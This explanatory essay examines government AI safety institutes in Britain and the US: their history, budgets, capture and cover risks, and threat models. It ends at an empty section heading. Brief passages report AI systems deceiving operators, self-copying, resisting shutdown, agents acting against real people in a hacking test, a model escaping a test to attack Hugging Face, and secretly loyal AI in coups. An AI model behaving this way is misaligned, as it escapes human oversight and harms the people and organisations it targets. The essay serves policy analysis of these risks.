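# Government AI safety institutes: when support for them helps and when it backfires

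## What are the AI safety institutes, and why did people worried about AI support them?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, usually without any power to regulate. Britain and the United States announced the first two in the same week of November 2023, around the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Governments wanted such bodies for several reasons, including national prestige. Many of the people who campaigned for the institutes, advised them or went to work in them did so because they feared that AI could cause a catastrophe.

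A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a lab is a company that develops frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Pre-deployment testing is the testing of a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before the lab releases it to the public. For example, a tester may measure how much a model helps an untrained person plan a cyberattack, then try to trick it into giving help that the lab trained it to refuse.

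Two people who both ask for "safety testing" can want quite different tests, because what a tester looks for depends on the threat model, an account of how AI would lead to catastrophe. In one threat model, a terrorist makes a pathogen with a chatbot's help, and a chatbot that reliably refuses is a large part of the protection. In another, the AI system deceives its operators, copies itself to other computers and resists attempts to shut it down. Refusing to help terrorists doesn't prevent that, so testers have to look for deception and self-copying instead.

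### Two institutes without powers

The British institute began as a taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary announced it in April 2023, and Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it. Within the year it was called the Foundation Model Taskforce, then the Frontier AI Taskforce and finally the AI Safety Institute, according to *National Institutions for AI Safety* by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It became permanent when it took the last name, which the UK government announced on 2 November in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

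In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave the new institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its staff would test advanced systems, do basic research on AI safety, and pass information between labs, governments, academics and the public. Early tests would examine whether systems could help criminals and weapon-makers, how they might affect society, such as through bias or manipulation, how strong their safeguards were, and whether people could lose control of systems that deceive, replicate or adapt to human attempts to intervene. So from the start, the institute's remit included the threats that people worried about catastrophe had in mind, alongside other concerns.

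The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In a press release headed *At the Direction of President Biden*, the US Department of Commerce (2023) linked the institute to the executive order on AI that Biden had signed a few days before. The institute's staff were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks.

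Neither institute could compel a lab to hand over a model or block a release. The British department wrote that its institute was "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions". The leading labs had promised the taskforce priority access to their systems, and the department hoped they would give the institute the same access. At Bletchley, nine companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, according to *AI Safety Institute: third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024). The American institute also relied on agreements, first with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and then, as MeriTalk reported in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

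Three years later the British institute still had no such powers. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) praise the institute's record but note that it relies on the labs' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee came to the same view in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026). It warned that as long as labs cooperate only by choice, the government cannot count on seeing a new model before its release, hearing about incidents, or getting any action when public testers and a company disagree about a model's safety.

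The British and American institutes differ far more in size than in legal standing. In the first half of 2026, the website of the AI Security Institute, as the British body now calls itself, listed funding of £66 million per financial year, priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, and over £15 million in research grants. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced another £120 million for it in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*. The American institute is much smaller, although the United States is home to most of the leading labs. It started with a promise of up to $10 million and has not grown much. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story by Garance Burke on ABC News, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget.

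| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Names | AI Safety Institute (November 2023); AI Security Institute, AISI (February 2025) | US AI Safety Institute (November 2023); Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
| Parent | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; Cabinet Office since July 2026 | NIST, in the Department of Commerce |
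| Budget | £100 million for the taskforce at the start; £66 million a year by 2026; additional £120 million announced October 2026 | Up to $10 million to set it up (2024); $10 million a year (November 2026) |
| Staff | 23 technical researchers (February 2024); more than 100 technical staff (2026) | "Tiny", with no permanent leader in November 2026, according to ABC News |

The British institute moved to a different department because the government broke up its old one, as set out in *Machinery of Government changes*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan. In May 2024, the US Department of Commerce announced plans to link such institutes in a global network.

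### The case for building them

The simplest argument was that governments did not employ people who understood the technology. In the *Frontier AI Taskforce first progress report*, of September 2023, Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June he found one frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. Eleven weeks later, his researchers had more than 50 years of frontier experience between them. Hogarth kept using this crude measure, and by January 2024 the total was 168 years. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added that hiring consultants would not be enough, because some tests bear on national security and testers need very sensitive knowledge to run them. For example, a tester checking whether a model gives useful advice on weapons has to be able to recognise such advice.

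The argument closest to supporters' own worries was that the institutes could give early warning of harm. The Center for AI Safety based this argument on the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easy to steer while it is new, before anyone knows what harm it will do, but hard to change once the harm is plain, because by then it is in use everywhere. Governments can reduce this problem by learning about the harm sooner, and the Center saw the new bodies in Britain, the United States and Singapore as attempts to do that. The British department expected better tests to serve as "an early warning system for some of the most concerning risks", but cautioned that tests might miss the limits of what a model can do.

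Another concern was that in 2023 most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that made them. The British department complained that there was no common standard of quality and that nobody outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. Hogarth said AI companies were "marking their own homework". A public institute could run its own tests, free of commercial pressure, and publish methods for others to use.

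Finally, advocates saw the institutes as a base for later regulation. The department said that understanding the risks was a "first step" that would then inform Britain's rules for AI, and it hoped the evidence would also support international governance. The institutes were set up to find risks, without the power to make labs fix them, so for anyone worried about catastrophe, much of their value depends on this argument. If staff discover that a new model can help to build a weapon, they can tell the lab, which may fix the problem. If it does not, protection depends on a minister or legislature with the authority and the will to intervene.

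Many people accepted most of this case without believing in an AI catastrophe. Hogarth's 2024 report includes praise for the British institute from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. LeCun considered the field "rife with wild speculations" and hoped the institute would bring "hard data" to it and ease the fears that had led many others to support the institute.

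### What supporters did

In the United States, people worried about AI lobbied for funding and for a law. The Center for AI Safety was one of five organisations behind an April 2024 letter asking Congress to meet a $48 million request for NIST's research account and to fund NIST's AI work, including the new institute. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), another of the five, counted more than 80 signatories. They included the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, both known for warning about superhuman AI, as well as OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

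A second letter followed in October. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation headed the list of signatories (ITI and ARI, 2024). They asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to write the institute, which then existed at the president's direction, into law before the end of the year. Two bills had already passed committee, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House. The signatories asked the two chambers to agree on a final text that would also give the institute resources for research and pre-deployment testing.

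The signatories based their case on American leadership, competitiveness and national security, and on the danger of "letting other countries write the rules for this powerful technology". They did not mention catastrophe, presumably because doing so would have made it harder to bring together the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Lockheed Martin, Palantir, the National Retail Federation, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This approach was an effective way to build a coalition. It also meant that the labs were asking Congress to fund the people who would examine their models, and that the public case for the institute rested partly on aims that a later government could pursue without caring about catastrophe.

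In Britain, supporters could take part more directly. Hogarth's first advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who later chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, and Paul Christiano, who had run a team at OpenAI working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Christiano had since co-founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team, ARC Evals, had already checked whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could replicate on their own. ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety were among the taskforce's first partners. The board also included national security officials, among them the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so the security services were involved well before "security" was added to the project's name.

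By September 2023 the taskforce had hired researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and three AI safety organisations: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Jade Leung came from OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, became a research director in February 2024. Hogarth recalled that in 2023 a potential recruit had doubted the taskforce would "ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving". Irving was still on the staff in 2026, as chief scientist, and the Cabinet Office announced Leung's promotion that year in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

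Taxpayers paid for the institutes, while philanthropic money went to organisations around them, especially the RAND Corporation, a large American think tank. A hostile Daily Beast article, *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, reported that RAND had taken $25 million from Open Philanthropy and had heavily shaped Biden's executive order. Open Philanthropy is the foundation of the Facebook billionaire Dustin Moskovitz and a major funder of work on AI catastrophe. RAND researchers also worked with the British taskforce, and NIST considered giving RAND a grant connected to the American institute. In December 2023, members of both parties on the House Science Committee complained to NIST that it lacked transparency and had not announced a competition for such grants.

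### Doubts at the time

The sharpest dispute was over Christiano. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named him head of AI safety at the American institute on 16 April 2024 (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Before the announcement, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported that staff and scientists were threatening to resign. They reportedly objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, the view that the long-term future should weigh heavily in moral decisions. They feared for the institute's objectivity, and one source claimed that officials had rushed the hiring.

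The report deserves limited weight because it rested on at least two anonymous sources, whom VentureBeat did not identify as NIST employees. In the same article, Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, which also supported the institute, defended Christiano as "extremely qualified" for work that the executive order required, such as assessing chemical, biological and nuclear risks. But he understood why measurement scientists might be uneasy about a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks", and he thought the department's leaders had to keep appointments consistent with NIST's methods.

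The quarrel over one man reflected a disagreement about which AI risks to focus on. VentureBeat summarised the critics' view that a preoccupation with extinction was drawing attention away from harms that could already be measured, such as bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity failures. The institutes' founding papers only partly support this complaint. Societal harms were among the British institute's first four testing areas, and NIST's tasks included authenticating AI-generated content. But most of the supporters who joined were known for their work on extinction risk, and an institute's staff have much influence over how it spends its time.

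British critics worried more about conflicts of interest. Byline Times (2023) pointed out that when Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, Christiano worked for OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, and lived with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising the Alignment Research Center, the taskforce's partner. The department did not answer when Byline Times asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The campaign group The Citizens, in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), looked at Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the taskforce's advisory board and Sunak's representative for the summit. Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two of DeepMind's founders, had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First.

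Neither connection is evidence that anyone went easy on a lab. Both pieces appeared in October 2023, before Hogarth announced in February 2024 that pre-deployment testing had begun. The critics were asking who would choose the tests. Few people knew enough to choose them, and most of those people already had ties to a lab, to a funder such as Open Philanthropy, or to both.

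## How could support for an institute end up doing harm?

Support for an AI safety institute can fail without doing harm. Suppose a foundation pays to train twenty researchers, they all take jobs at an institute, and the labs ignore everything they find. The money and effort are wasted, and the world is about as dangerous as it would have been anyway. If the labs do fix the flaws that the researchers find, but ministers then halve the budget, the researchers will find fewer flaws and the support will do less good, but still some.

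A value reversal happens when support that was doing good starts doing harm, compared with what would have happened without it. For example, an institute's reports might reassure a parliament that was about to pass a binding law on AI. If the parliament drops the law, AI labs face weaker checks than if nobody had tested anything.

The effect of supporting an institute depends on what would have happened without that support. Governments had their own reasons for wanting an institute, and might well have set one up anyway, with different staff and a shorter list of risks. So a supporter has to ask what their own money, signature or work changes. Staff who make a harmful institute less harmful do good by working there. But support can also do harm at an institute that does modest good. If famous safety researchers on its staff lead outsiders to trust it far too much, the harm from that misplaced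 trust may outweigh the good those researchers do by testing.

Whether a supporter can undo the decision is a separate question from whether the support does harm. A researcher can resign within a month or so, but a foundation can't recover a grant that the recipient has spent, and a group that lobbied for a statute can't repeal it. Yet a permanent statute may do good for decades, and a job that someone is free to leave may do harm from the first day. Being able to withdraw matters only because it might limit the damage after a reversal.

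### Industry capture and political capture

The classic account of how public bodies come to serve private interests is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler. He argued that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. An industry may want subsidies from the state, but Stigler thought it would usually prefer barriers against new rivals, restrictions on competing products, or fixed prices. By the early 1930s, for instance, every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

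People now associate Stigler's article with "regulatory capture", although he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. His theory fits an AI safety institute only loosely, because everything on Stigler's list depends on the state's power to coerce. An institute that cannot block a release cannot keep a lab's rivals out of the market. But it can write standards, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how technology companies promote standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that competitors with fewer resources will struggle to comply.

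An institute is captured by industry when its agenda or findings come to serve the interests of the companies it examines. Capture would more often weaken scrutiny of those companies than turn it against their competitors. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms make rules or enforcement less strict than the law intended or the public interest requires. A lab might, for example, persuade testers to drop a test that its model keeps failing. Carpenter and Moss also discuss "cultural capture", a term from the legal scholar James Kwak for what happens when officials who deal with an industry every day come to think as it does. These officials find it hard to imagine another approach and may not notice that their thinking has changed.

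*Law Proofing the Future* gives three reasons why AI is especially prone to capture: the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. The people Hogarth hired in 2023 narrowed the knowledge gap, but many of them had learned to think about AI inside a lab or among its close collaborators.

Political capture occurs when those in office bend an institute's agenda, staffing or findings to their own aims. Stigler mentioned in passing that an industry may be "singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes", and politicians can use a testing body in the same way. An official might ask for a harsh report on a company that has offended the president, or a quick one on a company whose executives have donated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more generally that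 capture by industry is far from the only problem with a central AI regulator. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds that when a few officials hold the power, companies put their effort into pleasing them. Political and industry capture can then reinforce each other, because officials can offer companies lenient testing in exchange for loyalty.

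Political capture is harder to identify, since elected governments are entitled to change what their agencies do. A minister who announces that an institute will spend more time on cyberattacks and less on bias has made a public political choice that voters can object to. Supporters may think it's a bad choice, but that doesn't mean anyone has corrupted the institute's work. If the minister suppressed a finding, or chose which labs to test based on the labs' politics, that would be much clearer evidence of capture.

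### What counts as evidence of capture

Carpenter and Moss think people allege regulatory capture far too easily. They define capture as a consistent or repeated shift in regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, which the industry brings about on purpose. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that others could disprove, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Showing that the industry benefited isn't enough, because firms can also benefit by coincidence, through an official's mistake, or as a by-product of a good rule.

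The first of these tasks, identifying the public interest, is harder when an institute has no statute. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket inferring the public interest from laws that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Neither institute began with such a law. The nearest substitute is a founding document such as the British institute's mission statement, but that statement is vague and any later minister can rewrite it.

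Showing that the industry caused the change is harder still. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* distinguishes lobbying, which people can observe, from influence, which they have to infer by estimating what officials would have done if nobody had lobbied them. If testers drop a test a week after a lab complains about it, the lab may have pressured them, or it may have been right that the test was badly designed.

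Carpenter and Moss accept that their strict standard will miss some real cases because they think false alarms are now much more common. That is reasonable for scholars, but a researcher deciding whether to stay at an institute can't wait for that kind of proof. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that citizens and policymakers will almost always have to judge on inconclusive data.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between weak and strong capture. In weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. In strong capture, the damage is so great that the public would do better with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. They expect some weak capture to be fairly common, and in their book's case studies of American agencies, capture was far from complete. So if labs have some influence over an institute, it is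 probably worth less than it could be, but a supporter would need to know much more before concluding that it does harm. Where an industry has already weakened its overseer, closing the body may just remove the oversight that is left, which is why Carpenter and Moss suggest replacement in severe cases of corrosive capture.

### Cover

A lab gains cover when an institute's involvement gives it more credibility than the scrutiny justifies, and so weakens pressure for stronger checks. Carpenter and Moss reprint a famous early description of something very similar, an 1892 letter to a railway president from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised him not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, whose functions the courts had by then limited. The commission, he wrote, "satisfies the popular clamor for a government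 supervision of railroads" while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to take the railways' side more as it aged, and to protect them against "hasty and crude legislation". Carpenter and Moss caution that the letter is only the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter, and doesn't prove that the commission went on to behave this way.

An AI safety institute might provide cover if a lab gives it a week to test a new model. The staff have time to test for some dangers but not others, and they report honestly on the ones they tested. When the lab releases the model, it mentions that the government has tested it. Legislators, few of whom read the report, assume that the model is safe, and a bill that would have required stronger checks loses votes. An institute can therefore provide cover without being captured, and the cover may be greatest when its testers have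 an excellent reputation.

The British department seems to have recognized the danger in 2023, when it wrote that its institute would not designate any system as safe. A disclaimer helps, but officials can't control how a company or a newspaper describes the institute's work.

The harm done by giving a lab political cover depends on whether a serious law would otherwise have passed. If no legislature was going to pass one, the lab's extra credibility does little harm, and the institute's tests may be the only outside scrutiny. If a strong law was close, cover could prevent most of the protection it would have brought. Test results can also push legislators to act, as many supporters hoped.

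### A worked example

A supporter might weigh these possibilities as in this example, which uses invented numbers. The supporter expects an institute to turn out in one of three ways, and scores each by comparing it with what would happen without the support.

| Outcome | Value | Probability | Value × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight: the institute's scrutiny changes what labs do | +10 | 0.5 | +5.0 |
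| Ineffective institute | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Cover | −6 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Expected value | | | +3.8 |

The support looks worthwhile, despite a one-in-five chance of doing harm. If we leave out the ineffective institute, support leads to either oversight or cover. With *p* as the probability of cover, the expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 10 − 16*p*. In this two-outcome case, support would stop being worthwhile if *p* reached 10/16, or 0.625.

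The threshold is lower if the institute may also achieve nothing. If we restore the 0.3 chance of an ineffective institute, the probability of oversight falls to 0.7 − *p*, the expected value is 7 − 16*p*, and support breaks even when *p* is about 0.44. An ineffective institute does no harm in itself, but the chance of getting one reduces the chance of oversight, the benefit that justifies risking cover.

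The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. With the probabilities in the table, support breaks even when cover is worth −25. Someone might choose a number that low if they think a binding law was close and the institute took its place. Two potential supporters can therefore agree about how an institute behaves and how likely cover is, but disagree about whether to help it, because they disagree about what a legislature would have done without it.

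Now suppose that supporters can recognise cover early and withdraw, which cuts the harm from −6 to −2. The expected value rises to 5 − 0.4 = 4.6. The option to leave seems to add 0.8, so a supporter might feel fairly safe joining to see what happens.

That last step is weak because the institute may keep running after its supporters leave, since taxpayers fund it and ministers can hire other people. If the labs go on citing its tests, the harm stays at −6 and the expected value goes back to 3.8. The cover it gives the labs depends on its reputation, so a departure reduces that cover only if legislators and the public notice. A researcher who leaves quietly for a better-paid job takes their skill with them but leaves behind much of the credibility they lent.

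Leaving may also make things worse. The people most likely to resign over a buried finding are also the most likely to have objected to it, and their replacements may be more obliging. Suppose that staying with an institute that is serving as cover has a value of −6, while leaving has a value of −2 if it works and −10 if it backfires. Leaving is then better only if the chance of its working is more than even, because at even odds its average value is also −6.

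Finally, supporters can mistakenly leave an institute that is providing oversight. From inside, an institute that keeps quiet about its results because the labs have captured it can look much like one that keeps quiet because the results are dangerous to publish. Suppose that leaving an institute that was providing oversight cuts its value from +10 to +4. If supporters make this mistake more than about 27% of the time, their mistakes lose more value than the 0.8 that the option to leave was worth.

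A single score also doesn't show that people disagree about what the institute is supposed to prevent. The same change can help it reduce one danger while making another worse. The most important example is a shift toward security, which means more work on hostile states and criminals, closer ties to intelligence agencies, and usually more secrecy.

### Loss of control

An institute helps guard against loss of control of AI if its staff can test a model before release for deception, self-copying and resistance to shutdown, and if somebody acts on the results.

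Support for an institute becomes harmful if people take the institute's tests for other dangers as tests for this one. If a lab announces that a government has tested its model, but the government checked only whether the model refuses to help with weapons, legislators may worry less about a danger that nobody has examined. The testing itself also carries some risk. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) acted against real people and organisations during a British hacking test in July. The technical report that Willison (2026) quotes records 19 such cases in 122 attempts, with no known real-world harm.

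A shift toward security makes an institute less valuable here if it moves staff from studying deceptive models to studying foreign hackers. But security specialists are used to isolating a system, watching it and assuming it may be hostile, and those habits also help in controlling an AI. The British institute's security team uncovered the July incident by noticing unusual data transfers.

Whether support helps or harms depends heavily on who does the work. *Locked Down* (2026), by the policy writer Anton Leicht, discusses an OpenAI model that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Leicht writes that people worried about safety were glad that Redwood Research and the testing group METR were asked to examine what had gone wrong. Many would have felt much worse if the job had gone to an "underequipped and overconfident intelligence agency".

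### Misuse for weapons and cyberattacks

Government testers have their clearest advantage over everyone else when the danger is misuse, because they have access to secret knowledge about weapons. They can also tell a lab how its safeguards fail without making the details public.

An institute's work would do harm if it gave false confidence in a lab's safeguards. Leicht describes how US officials accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 after the company explained its classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests so the model refuses them. This approach can't protect an open model, which anybody can download, because users can train the safeguards out. An institute that approved of a lab's filters might be right about that lab's model and still leave ministers unprepared for an open model with the same abilities. An institute's list of a model's most dangerous skills would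 also help an attacker who stole the list, or a government that wanted those skills for its own hackers.

When an institute turns toward security work, the clearest gain is in countering misuse. The institute gets staff with clearances, better protection for its results, and direct contact with the people who defend networks. But outsiders find it harder to judge its tests. Leicht expects that once important information is classified, intelligence agencies will keep arguing that only they have the knowledge and facilities to handle AI policy, and that each round of secrecy will strengthen the argument for the next.

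### A race between states

In this threat model, the United States and China each cut corners on safety because they fear the other will get ahead. An institute could help by developing tests that both sides trust. It could also tell its own government how far ahead or behind the country is, which might calm a government that was exaggerating its rival's progress. The network of institutes that the US Department of Commerce announced in 2024 could spread common methods among friendly countries, although agreeing on methods with a rival would be much harder.

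An institute would do harm if its government used it mainly to beat other countries at AI. Its staff might spend their time reporting on weaknesses in foreign models, or writing standards that favour domestic companies. The case American campaigners made to Congress in October 2024 would support this use.

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine such effects for a far bigger intervention, in which Western countries merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They suggest that pooling computing power might speed up the American project and widen its lead. A wider lead could reduce the race, because the United States could slow down at the most dangerous stage and still stay ahead. But China might respond by pooling its own resources.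 And if the US government had justified the merger as necessary to beat China, it would find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

Hadshar and Davidson are similarly uncertain about theft. A single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it would be a more tempting target, so spies might attack it earlier and with more resources. They call their paper a rough research note and say they are not very confident in its conclusions.

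The same reasoning applies to an institute, on a smaller scale. An institute that turns to security might help labs protect their models from theft, which weakens a rival's position and may give the leading country time to be careful. It might also tell ministers every month that the country must stay ahead, which makes them less likely to use that time. The British and American institutes could do both, and it's hard to say which effect would be larger.

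### Concentration of power in a government

For someone who fears that a few people will use AI to seize power, the government that runs the institute is one of the dangers. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI would remove an old obstacle to coups, the need for many people to cooperate. They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system that others come to rely on. Or a small group could have exclusive access to AI abilities useful for a coup, such as planning, persuasion or hacking. The plotters might be heads of state, military officers or the heads of an AI company.

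Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) argues that solving alignment is not enough, because even a perfectly aligned AI would be catastrophic if it loyally served somebody staging a coup. It gives the example of South Korea's constitutional crisis of 2024, when several military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse. An obedient AI system in their place might have carried the orders out.

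An institute could help by looking for secret loyalties in AI systems, checking that the systems a government buys will refuse unlawful orders, and reporting its findings to the legislature as well as to ministers. It would be particularly useful for detecting a plot inside a lab, because hardly anyone else has the access and skill to do so.

The same institute may be useless or even harmful against a plot by the government. Both institutes belong to the executive branch, and their staff see powerful models before legislators, judges or journalists do. Contributors to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, start from the hypothesis that advances in AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of the other branches unless policy prevents it. Forethought notes that a 2026 executive order will give parts of the US government privileged access to frontier models for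 up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Nonzero's *Trump's Time-Release AI Power Grab* (2026) warns that a president could in theory use the most powerful AI for repression while keeping it from rival centres of power. An institute would contribute to this risk if it made early government access routine and gave it a good reputation.

Shifting an institute's focus to security mostly makes it less useful for guarding against a coup. The shift moves knowledge towards the military and intelligence agencies, which a coup would need and where legislators have the most trouble following it. The one exception is that people who can find instructions hidden in a model by a foreign spy could also find those hidden by a chief executive. But that helps only if they can report what they find to someone the plotters don't control.

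Even people who worry mainly about misaligned AI may have their own reason to keep an institute from strengthening one faction of a government, because a human coup attempt could also give misaligned systems an easy opportunity. A participant in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* made this argument in reply to the view that a seizure of power by people would reduce the chance of a seizure by AI just as much as it reduced the chance that nobody seizes power. According to the reply, anyone attempting a coup with AI has to trust it with the job, and can't easily use other people to control it at the same time. The participant allowed that a successful coup would be some evidence for alignment, because the AI systems would have taken over a country and then handed it to the person who gave the orders.

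### Is government control coming anyway?

An institute that only tests models still gives officials access, expertise and working relationships that they would need for tighter control of the labs, though this is far from the government running them. How much a supporter should value an institute therefore depends partly on whether tighter control is desirable.

There are serious arguments for a centralized AGI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) observes that private companies are building a technology that experts think could threaten national security and even human survival, with very little government oversight. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a scenario in which the first project to build AGI becomes so powerful that it amounts to a world government. In that case, it would be better for a coalition of democratic governments to lead the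 project than a company or a single state, and for the arrangement to have a time limit. This argument offers little support for an institute that answers to one government and one party.

Thierer replies that central control brings cronyism and eventually a regulated monopoly. Hadshar and Davidson are less certain, but their best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. They doubt that checks and balances written in advance would hold once the project had that much power. They also warn against being very confident that centralisation would be good.

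State control can begin without a law that nationalises a company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, expects it to arrive through equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and companies' dependence on government contracts. Leicht thinks much of it is unavoidable, because the security risks are real and no state will tolerate dangerous AI in everyone's hands. On this view, people can still influence how widely power is spread within the state and outside it. Leicht therefore wants civilian agencies to stay involved, since Congress can supervise them more easily than it can supervise intelligence agencies, and wants independent testing companies to become better at testing than the National Security Agency.

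If Leicht is right, supporting a civilian institute does good even when the institute is secretive and somewhat politicised, because otherwise an intelligence agency would do the same work with less supervision. Hadshar and Davidson reject the idea that centralisation is inevitable. If they are right, supporting a capable institute might make tighter control easier, because the institute would show ministers that such control is possible and train the people who would carry it out.

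## What did the 2025 renamings change?

Britain and the United States both took the word "safety" out of their institutes' names in 2025. Britain did so in February, but over the following year its institute increased its research on keeping AI under human control. The United States did so in June, and the Commerce Department also told its institute to assess Chinese AI and to oppose foreign regulation of American technology.

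### Britain, February 2025

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the British change on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference. In a press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government tied the new name to "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute and the Home Office would jointly run a new criminal misuse team, which would look for ways to stop people making child abuse images with AI. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, and the National Cyber Security Centre. The government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

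Most of the criticism concerned one sentence, which said that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle insisted in the same release that its work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, still the chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. These statements are not entirely consistent. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* noted that Rishi Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would explore "social harms like bias and misinformation" as well as the most extreme risks. The institute's stated remit therefore narrowed, even if its staff had spent little time on bias.

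The release did not mention the danger of people losing control of AI, and Meyer (2025), in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, inferred that the institute no longer seemed to be working on it. The inference was reasonable at the time but turned out to be wrong. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users, and that the government must not ignore them. In a written statement to Parliament that day, *AI Security Institute*, he called the institute "critical to this mission".

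In his letter, Kyle also assigned the work on bias to other parts of his department, naming a programme on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. As he described them, neither involves testing frontier models for bias, so that testing may have ended. The defence partnership was less new than the press release made it sound. Kyle listed the defence laboratory among partners with whom the institute would "continue to work closely", and the director of GCHQ had sat on Hogarth's first advisory board. The new elements were the criminal misuse team and an instruction to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed".

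Meyer thought that Britain was aligning itself with Donald Trump. In the same week, Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come "to talk about AI safety". The British government gave its own reasons for refusing, including a lack of "practical clarity" about global governance. But the institute had never had the job of policing speech, so the decision to rule it out suggests that ministers had an American audience in mind.

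### The United States, June 2025

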